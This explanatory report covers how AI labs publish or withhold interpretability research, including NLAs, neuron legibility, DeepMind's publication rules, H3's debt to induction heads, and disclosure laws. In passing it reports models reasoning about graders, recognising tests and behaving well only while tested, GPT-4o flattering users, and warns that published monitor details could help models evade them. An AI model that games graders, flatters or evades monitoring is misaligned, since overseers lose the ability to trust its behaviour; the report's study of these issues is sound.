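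Six months later, Bazzani, an Anthropic fellow, and Mossing, who works at Anthropic, published a new version. Their NLA reads 28 layers at once instead of one, along with a learned summary of earlier tokens. In a short final phase of training, another model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The published version did better than the earlier one on most of their tests.

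They also found that longer training changes what an NLA is good at. Scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. By round 500, the NLAs had mostly kept getting better at revealing secret words, but had got worse at naming the technique behind a maths answer or the period in which a book was written. Two labs could follow the same paper, stop training at different points, and end up with tools that miss different things.

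Anthropic might have adopted all of these changes or none. When it released NLAs, it said it was working to make them cheaper and more reliable, so they have probably changed since May. Bazzani and Mossing mention that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader. This shows that Anthropic kept using NLAs after the audits described in the original paper, but it doesn't show which version it used.

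### Are neurons legible in models nobody can inspect?

Outsiders may not need a lab's tools if models are easier to read than most researchers thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that people can understand most individual neurons in modern models directly. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped establish the opposite view in his earlier work on image models.

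He preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as the open-weight Kimi K3. For comparison, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

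Cammarata thinks many neurons looked incoherent because they had grown outwards from a simple starting point. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the things it detected were unrelated.

If Cammarata is right, outsiders could skip much of the expensive work of training transcoders and SAEs. His numbers are still uncertain, because they depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He also says the sets he examined more closely were relatively small.

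In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but raised two further doubts. The writer regretted that nobody outside the labs knows whether it applies to models with non-public architectures, but expects at least some of it to transfer. The second doubt concerns the text that Goodfire used, because neurons might make sense on ordinary documents but much less on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The writer suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

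Cammarata's own experiments give some reason to worry about differences in architecture. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He thinks modern designs generally help, but if a few changes can make such a difference, results from Qwen and Kimi are only moderate evidence about a closed model whose design is secret. Similar results across several large open models make it more likely that the finding transfers, and a lab could find out fairly quickly whether it holds for its own model.

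### What should readers infer from silence?

If a lab is known to have tried a method but has published nothing about how well it worked, whether readers should conclude that the method failed depends on how often the lab would have published a success.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Before hearing anything, an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the method works. The lab would publish 60% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Silence then has a probability of 40% if the method works and 80% if it doesn't, so

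P(works | silence) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

Silence is bad news here, and it lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%.

Now suppose that the lab keeps most of its successes secret and would publish a working method only 10% of the time. It would still publish 20% of its failures, perhaps because they are safe to share. Silence then has a probability of 90% if the method works, so

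P(works | silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The same silence now tells the outsider almost nothing, and slightly favours the view that the method works.

Outsiders usually don't know which of the two policies a lab follows. If they consider both equally likely, they would expect silence about a working method 65% of the time, the average of 40% and 90%. The estimate then falls only to about 45%. To learn much more from silence, they would need to know what the lab tends to hold back.

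## What do labs hold back to protect commercial advantage?

All three frontier labs withhold details of how they build their models, and Google DeepMind reportedly delays some research papers for competitive reasons. It is much less clear whether any of them holds back interpretability work to stay ahead of rivals. The reporting on DeepMind's publication rules covers its AI research in general and doesn't name an interpretability paper.

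### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former Google DeepMind research scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which relays the main claims, DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month wait for "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. The company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

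One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built their language models on it.

Seven sources is a good number for a story like this, but some claims depend on fewer. Three former researchers described the reluctance to help competitors or embarrass Gemini, and two people described the need to convince colleagues. Scientists who want to publish may also notice the papers a company blocks more than those it approves.

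According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Commercial advantage doesn't explain this, since Google would presumably be happy to publish a rival's weaknesses. Perhaps it wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. According to a fuller version of its defence on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, researchers now learn early on what they can publish, so they waste less effort, and the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This doesn't really contradict the report, because a company could publish hundreds of papers and still delay the few that matter most to its competitors.

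### Did the rules drive researchers away?

DeepMind has since become less attractive to researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, Fortune, August 2026) cites figures from Zeki Data, which tracks research and engineering staff from public information. The number of such staff DeepMind hired for each one who left fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 the company made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but three years later it made only 18.6% of them.

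Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The evidence for this is weak. Two figures three years apart can't show whether the decline sped up when the rules changed. The five current and former staff who explained the departures to Nolan mentioned large cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and shares in rivals that were about to go public.

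The reasons for the most famous departures are also unclear. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that neither had publicly said why he left, and suggested the simplest explanation might be money.

Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep plenty of their research secret, yet in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. If secrecy were the main reason people leave a lab, these two should be struggling to keep staff as well. The rules probably mattered to some people who had joined DeepMind to do open research, but they look like a minor cause of the overall decline.

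### Do the rules apply to interpretability?

Google's publication rules could plausibly hold back interpretability papers. A paper explaining why Gemini makes a particular mistake would be about generative AI and might embarrass Google. If it also explained how to fix the mistake, it might help a competitor. This is an inference from the reported wording of the rules.

DeepMind's interpretability team kept publishing after the Financial Times report. Eight months later, in December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues published the team's new strategy, including how it chooses problems, which a company intent on secrecy might have withheld. The January 2026 paper on probes is better evidence of openness, because it describes part of a safeguard that Google runs on Gemini.

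Neither publication rules out an embargo. A paper held for six months looks the same as one published immediately, so the probe paper could have been ready in July 2025. The team's negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also compatible with an embargo, since they reflected badly on a method and not on Gemini. To find out whether the rules apply, outsiders would need the dates the team submitted papers for internal review, or an account from someone who has been through it.

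### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they publish

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks in general, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in that area. The essay classes interpretability as part of "alignment science", so the restriction doesn't apply to it.

Anthropic's publications fit this policy. Its *Research* page lists seven areas, none devoted to pretraining or model architecture. Interpretability is one of the seven, with 35 posts. In October 2026, Anthropic described its latest version of the J-lens and released the code, the trained lenses and an interactive demo.

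The stated reason for the policy is safety, but keeping capabilities research secret also benefits the company commercially by stopping competitors from copying it. Outsiders can't tell from the policy how much each motive matters.

The policy also requires Anthropic to decide which research is about safety and which is about capabilities, and interpretability is often about both. Its 2025 paper on persona vectors is a good example. The researchers wanted to predict whether a set of training data would give a model an unwanted trait, such as a habit of flattering users. For each prompt, they compared the model's activations for the response in the training data with its activations for the response it would have given anyway. They then measured how far the two differed along the trait's direction v:

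shift = average of (h_data − h_model) · v

A large positive shift is a warning that training on the data will push the model towards the trait. This helps with safety because a lab can remove the worst examples before training. But if someone found a direction for careful reasoning, the same calculation might help a lab choose data that makes its models more capable. Anthropic published the method, and the formula is the same for both uses.

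Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives them grounds to publish safety research even when a competitor would benefit, but it doesn't require them to publish any particular paper.

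In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If so, interpretability tools that help explain why a training run went wrong could become part of that plan, even if researchers built them for safety.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and to make sharing safety research more important. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. The following year, OpenAI published its SAE work on GPT-4's internals, but still did not disclose the model's size or how it had built the model.

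### How interpretability became valuable

Interpretability had little obvious commercial use for a long time, but that has changed, as OpenAI's interest in the startup Goodfire shows. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

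By comparison, Goodfire had earlier raised $50 million in a funding round that included Anthropic. The reported $5 billion comes from exploratory talks and would have paid for a team and its software as well as any secret methods. Still, it suggests that at least one frontier lab thinks interpretability could be worth billions.

Judging by the security breaches, the most immediate use of interpretability is debugging. When a model does something harmful, the lab needs to know whether the cause was a misunderstanding, a bad incentive in training or something else, because each has a different fix. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has recently put significant effort into such investigations, including some into cybersecurity incidents. The same skills would help a lab find out why a model keeps giving customers wrong answers.

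Debugging often leads back to the training data. Labs commonly train models on pairs of better and worse responses. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit that openly releases its models and training materials, points out that this can improve a model overall but weaken a safeguard in one context. Goodfire used Ai2's materials to trace unwanted behaviour that arose this way. A lab that can find the responsible examples can remove only those, which should take fewer resources than discarding the whole dataset or retraining by trial and error.

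Monitoring is valuable partly because some internal methods need so little compute. A simple probe on an activation of 5,000 numbers multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 10,000 operations per token. Having a separate model with 1 billion parameters read the same text would take about 2 billion operations per token, or 200,000 times as many. The probe may be less accurate, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can run it on everything and save the larger model for suspicious cases.

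The link with model design is more speculative. Goodfire wants people to be able to shape AI the way they shape software. If researchers knew what each part of a network contributed, they could in principle remove the parts that do little and improve the others. A lab would have a strong reason to keep such a discovery secret, because competitors could use it in their next models.

If a lab bought Goodfire, it would gain control over what Goodfire's researchers publish. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata. Cammarata published his findings on neurons while at Goodfire, but he might have needed permission to publish them at OpenAI.

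On 16 November, OpenAI also named Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as one of four organisations that would independently evaluate its models and safeguards. An evaluator will find it hard to be independent of a company that might buy it, and OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods.

### Methods leave with the people who know them

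Even if a lab publishes nothing, a researcher who leaves it still knows which layer worked best, which settings failed, and when to stop training. These details made a large difference to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and a new employer could otherwise spend months finding them. Trade secret law can stop researchers from taking files or revealing specific secrets, but it is much harder to stop them from using their experience to judge what to try next.

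Employers can use non-compete agreements to slow the spread of knowledge to competitors. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* describes contracts that stop DeepMind staff from joining a competitor for some time after they leave, while the company keeps paying them. Two former employees said that six months was common, and senior researchers had agreements lasting a year. The reported embargo on papers also lasts six months. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are based in California, where courts generally won't enforce non-compete agreements.

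A rough calculation suggests how quickly a secret could spread. According to Nolan, 13 of the 29 authors of the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 have left DeepMind. That is about 11% a year over five years. Suppose that 20 people know an unpublished method and each leaves at this rate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaves within a year is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%

About 60% of the people who recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the same is true here, the chance that at least one of the 20 leaves for one of those companies within a year is

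1 − (1 − 0.11 × 0.6)²⁰ ≈ 74%

The true figure could be higher or lower, because friends often leave together, so departures aren't independent, and someone who moves may work on another subject or keep the method secret. But a method known to a whole team probably won't stay inside one company for many years.

When a researcher takes a secret method to a new employer, the public gains little, because the new employer usually wants to keep the method secret too. Competitors may therefore learn the method before universities do, even though the secrecy rule was meant to keep it from competitors.

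### Reasons to publish anyway

Labs also gain from publishing. Interpretability papers help with recruitment, can earn the trust of customers and governments, and make a lab's claims about the safety of its models more persuasive. Lindsey lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the growing needs that interpretability can help meet.

These incentives give labs a reason to publish reassuring results more often than worrying ones. Suppose a lab runs 20 audits, ten with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones, and publishes nine of the reassuring results and three of the worrying ones. Then 75% of the published results are reassuring, compared with 50% of all the results, even though every published result is accurate. The reported reluctance at DeepMind to publish work that made Gemini look bad would have this effect, whether or not anyone intended to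 mislead.

Labs do publish bad news. DeepMind's team said that SAEs had disappointed it, and Anthropic reported that agents using NLAs usually failed in one set of audits. But these results reflect badly on research tools, which harms a company less than admitting a fault in the product it sells. Anthropic's investigations of its own models' misbehaviour are more impressive, although some of the incidents affected people and systems outside the company, so it might not have been able to keep them quiet. A lab would show more openness by publishing a serious flaw that it found with internal tools and that nobody outside would otherwise have noticed.

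## When could publishing interpretability findings do harm?

Publishing an interpretability finding could do harm by helping developers build more capable models before anyone knows how to make them safe. The usual evidence for this is H3, a network design that borrowed an idea from Anthropic's interpretability research. Publishing could also spoil a safety test if a later model is trained on text about the test. This harm has already affected how Anthropic designs its experiments.

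### The argument from capabilities

A discovery about how neural networks work may help anyone who wants to build a stronger one, because engineers usually find it easier to improve a machine they understand. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways this could happen. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might make it more capable, though they knew of no such case. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design. Or an interpretability tool might speed up ordinary development, because a team that can see whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer rounds of trial and error.

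They admitted that most past advances had come from trial and error and rough intuitions, with very little help from interpretability. But they did not find this very reassuring, because they expected better tools to help with both safety and capabilities. Interpretability might have contributed little so far only because its tools were not yet good enough to help with either.

They also thought that a few findings would account for most of the impact, which makes a clean record even less informative. Suppose that one publication in 100 does serious harm. The chance that five in a row do none is

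0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

and even 50 in a row would be harmless about 61% of the time.

Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer and concluded that researchers should weigh how much each piece of work helps safety against how much it helps capabilities. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can lead to new architectures or training methods. They thought detection methods such as probes were less risky, and that further examples of a known kind of finding carried very little risk. By these criteria, Google DeepMind's paper on probes was fairly safe to publish, while Cammarata's claim that most neurons are easy to understand deserved more thought before publication.

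They suggested showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. Between these extremes, a researcher can choose a safety forum, a preprint or a conference, which reach progressively more people who mainly want stronger models. They advised caution when in doubt, since nobody can reliably unpublish a result.

Shortly before, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, had argued for more secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023). He expected that if the field became successful enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capability improvements first, and that it would have to go private before finding them. He did not want it to do so immediately, because he guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities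 and that secrecy would stunt its growth. He proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share their work freely with each other and promise not to use it to build stronger models.

Without that promise, the argument gives little support to secrecy at a frontier lab. If a lab hides an insight from outsiders and uses it in its own next model, the world gets the extra capability anyway and other developers miss the safety benefit. Commenters on the post by Hobbhahn and Chan disagreed about how far this worry applied to Anthropic. One suspected that its interpretability team faced substantial pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities, while another expected the team to choose its own research almost freely, though both were guessing from outside the company.

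### Where the critics disagree

Everyone in these discussions agreed that far more people work on capabilities than on safety. One commenter argued that publishing must therefore be good for relative progress, because it helps the small field of interpretability much more than the large field of capabilities. Another argued that capabilities researchers, as the larger group, would make more use of any advance, especially since their problem is easier.

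A third commenter pointed out a gap in the second argument. If many ways to make models stronger already exist, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to an unsolved safety problem could add a great deal. This seems right, but it favours publication only if the finding is a real step towards solving the safety problem.

The case-by-case approach also requires researchers to be able to tell the two kinds of finding apart. One commenter doubted that they could, writing that "it's all one tech tree", and expected that people would often learn which insights had helped capabilities only years after publication. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought safety might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected anyone with that much insight to be able to build much stronger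 models too, and wanted the field to set up confidentiality agreements before it needed them.

Neel Nanda, who later led DeepMind's change of direction, worried more about which research people do than about whether they publish it. He thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, made much the same point. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a forum post from July 2023, also suggests choosing safer topics. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics who were excited about capabilities, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for it. He also thought newcomers worried far too much about their first projects.

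This advice is sensible for someone choosing a project, but less helpful to someone who has found a dangerous result while looking for something else. That is more likely to happen in exploratory work, and much interpretability research is exploratory.

### How H3 used induction heads

Most language models use attention, which lets each token use information from every earlier one. Attention works well, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead processes the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary, so its computation grows more slowly with length. In 2022, state space models were clearly worse at language than models that used attention.

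Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mr". The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

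Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to diagnose what state space models lacked. They tested small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model had to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it was given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and had to answer "2".

| Two-layer model | Induction task | Associative recall |
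|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They concluded that the older state space models could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens far apart. Their new layer, H3, supplies both abilities. It makes three signals from the input, called Q, K and V, and combines them as

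output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Suppose the model must remember that "a" goes with 2. When it reads "2", the short memory still holds the previous token, "a". The first multiplication stores the 2 in the long memory only because "a" came just before it. The long memory keeps the 2 for the rest of the sequence, and the second multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again.

H3 also did well on real text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for Gated State Spaces. When Fu and colleagues kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest, the mixed model scored 19.6, better than the transformer. They scaled this design up to 2.7 billion parameters, and at 1.3 billion it generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

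Interpretability's contribution to this is harder to judge. Gated State Spaces almost completely failed the induction task, yet with two attention layers it scored 19.8, and H3's advantage over it fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. The insight from induction heads therefore mattered much less in the mixed models, which were the ones that beat transformers. Fu and colleagues also took the associative recall task from a 2016 paper, drew on an older idea called linear attention, and wrote new software that made state space models run faster on standard chips.

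### How strong is the evidence from H3?

H3 was one of the reasons Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post from September 2023, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The case study predicts that neither H3 nor its successor Hyena will shorten the time to advanced AI by much, but takes H3 as a sign that understanding systems better can also make them more capable.

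Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances too, he wrote, but as far as he knew, none of these had improved the best models. Clever designs often help small models but not larger ones. Chan did not treat this as proof that publishing was safe, because so few capability advances last that a single one inspired by interpretability could matter a lot.

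Three months later, Gu and Dao (2023) built on H3's design in *Mamba*, which was much more successful. They again used an induction task to work out what was missing. Mamba's rules for handling a token depend on the token, rather than being fixed as in H3, so the model can keep an important word and forget filler. A version with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

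Mamba replaced much of H3's design. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to get by with fixed rules. But H3's "short convolution", which mixes each token with the few before it, lasted. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post by Mamba's developers, reports that most models of this family now use one, and traces it back through H3 to Anthropic's work on induction heads.

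By March 2024, Chan had partly changed his mind. He now considered this line of work the strongest evidence that interpretability can help capabilities. He also thought his earlier claim that such advances would not reach frontier models had become much weaker. He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had tested models on toy tasks long before anyone described induction heads.

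That seems about right. *Ophiology or how the Mamba architecture works*, an introduction for interpretability researchers, calls Mamba the result of years of capability research and mentions a 52-billion-parameter model from AI21 that uses it. So the idea did reach large models. Frontier labs don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached their models too. Even if it did, it would be hard to show that H3 would have come much later without Anthropic's paper.

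### Potts and the case for better models

Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, cites H3 as a success. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) answers critics who say that the field never improves anything. In one of his examples, researchers in 2013 developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was using, which led them to a record-breaking image classifier. In another, the discovery of "register tokens" improved transformers for images.

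Potts's examples support the premise that understanding models leads to better ones, but he wants more such improvements and doesn't want them kept secret. His definition of interpretability is also broad enough to include informal studies of how attention behaves. Capabilities researchers do these studies anyway, so secrecy in the interpretability teams would not stop them.

Potts also did not think interpretability had come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, for example, OpenAI appeared to have found and fixed the problem without interpretability. Someone who shares Soares's worries might find this half of Potts's assessment more alarming, because a field that improved capabilities and did nothing for safety would be a bad one to publicise. Potts's judgement is now dated, though, as Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders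 (NLAs) to help diagnose problems in its safety audits.

### Tests that a model has already read

Companies train language models on text from the internet, including papers about how to test language models. This caused a problem for Anthropic's auditing experiment with NLAs, because the model with the hidden motive came from an earlier Anthropic paper. An AI agent trained on that paper might recognise the model's odd habits and name the motive from memory instead of discovering it through the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 "because it is not aware of" the earlier work.

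This solution will not last, because later models' training data will probably include both papers. Researchers who want to repeat the experiment will then need an older auditor or a new hidden motive. An auditor trained on the answer would make every tool look better than it is.

A model that has read about a test may recognise it and behave well only while being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations of Opus 4.6 sometimes named a well-known coding benchmark while the model was working on it. Published tests can also mislead developers who train against them. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a developer might remove only the forms of deception that the tests cover, and recommended keeping some tests in reserve. Publishing the details of a monitor may also make it easier for people or models to defeat.

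Anthropic has already seen published research change a model. In May 2025, it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes brought up details from fictional scenarios in one of the company's papers on deceptive models. Transcripts from that research had entered the training data.

The standard precaution is a "canary string", a unique code that researchers put in a document so that developers can find it and leave it out of training. This works only if developers look for the code. It also misses news stories, summaries and forum posts that describe the test without copying the code. Developers could filter by subject instead, but a model trained without safety research would be less useful for doing such research.

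### What secrecy costs

If a lab keeps a method private, outsiders can't find its mistakes or improve it the way they did with the J-lens after Anthropic published it. Replying to Soares, the forum user 1a3orn argued that people underestimate this loss when they imagine one big insight will solve interpretability, because tools improve through thousands of small changes by people who use them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily in five years.

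Secrecy also leads people to duplicate work, much as Anthropic and Chalnev did with NLAs. Some duplication is useful, because two groups that reach the same design partly confirm each other's work. But that confirmation comes only after both have published, and until then each may spend months on problems the other has solved.

Withholding findings probably does the most harm to safety at other developers. A monitor that only Anthropic understands doesn't help with a dangerous model trained elsewhere. Delays matter too, since Amodei thinks interpretability is behind the rest of AI and must move fast to catch up. Six months is a long delay if models change substantially in that time.

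### When withholding would be right

For the capabilities argument to justify withholding a finding, four things would have to be true:

- The finding would make models noticeably more capable, and other researchers would not soon discover it themselves.
- The harm from those extra capabilities would outweigh the safety benefits of publishing, including the benefits at other developers.
- The secret would stay away from people who would use it to build stronger models. This is difficult when researchers often move between labs.
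- The lab would not use the finding to build stronger models itself.

NLAs fail the first test on current evidence, because they mainly explain what a model is representing and others had the idea too. The discovery of induction heads comes closer to passing because it helped people design better models. But publishing it also gave safety researchers one of their best examples of a mechanism inside a transformer, and the benefit to capabilities was hard to foresee. A general theory of how to build much more efficient networks might pass the first two tests, but it would be so valuable to the lab that found it that outsiders would have good reason to doubt the lab would leave it unused.

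The case for withholding test questions and answers is stronger. Other developers lose little if a lab keeps some of them private, and the lab gains no new way to make its models more capable. But outsiders can't check whether the hidden tests are any good.

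## Who outside the labs sees unpublished work, and what must labs disclose?

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a lab to publish its interpretability methods. Their AI laws deal with risk, so they require labs to explain how they assess dangerous models and, in some cases, to summarise the results. A few outside reviewers see much more than the public does, but only by agreement with the lab, which usually makes the final decision about which details they can share.

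### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage). With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

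The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. The company sends summaries of its assessments of these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and nobody can request the summaries under the state's public records law.

A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act does not require it to send that version to anyone.

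New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

The EU's AI Act gives officials the most access. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including their testing process and results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, the documentation must describe in detail how the developer evaluated the model, which could well cover an interpretability method. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand technical access, including to source code. None of the other rules comes as close to letting an outsider use white-box tools on a closed model. The Commission has been able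 to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its safety chapter, which requires them to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. The public gets a summary at most, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

| Rule | What the public gets | What officials get | Maximum penalty |
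|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries about internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act and code, EU | Summaries where needed | Full risk reports, and technical documentation on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

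Probably none of these rules would have stopped Anthropic from relying on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in a system card 91 days before explaining them. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A vague description of a real method would be hard to punish under that rule.

### What the labs promise beyond this

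SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a promise in that document becomes a legal duty. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's promises about risk reports are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary, and it publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53.

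System cards began as a custom, but a lab can now use one to satisfy part of SB 53. Anthropic's risk reports go further than the law requires by arguing for a conclusion as well as giving results. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The third is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim rests partly on the company's alignment assessment, where interpretability evidence would naturally belong. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

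Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It does not guarantee that it will meet these goals, and it can revise the policy behind them. The company changed its rules on redaction and on the review of risk reports between the August report and the one before it.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams. This may be the most important of its promises, because embedded evaluators can ask for evidence the company did not think to include. OpenAI announced a programme of embedded assessments in November.

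Google DeepMind publishes a safety framework and model cards, but its clearest equivalent to embedded evaluation is a pilot it joined with three competitors. The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

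### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, with varying access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see exactly what the public version would omit. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and discusses the redactions in the public version.

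A lab can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. Anthropic had summarised the results, so METR had no redactions to comment on, and it did not review whether the company should have left the evidence out. A rule that covers only redactions would not apply to such omissions, and a lab could withhold interpretability results in the same way.

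Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their October 2026 review of the August report's misalignment section on the internal version alone, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

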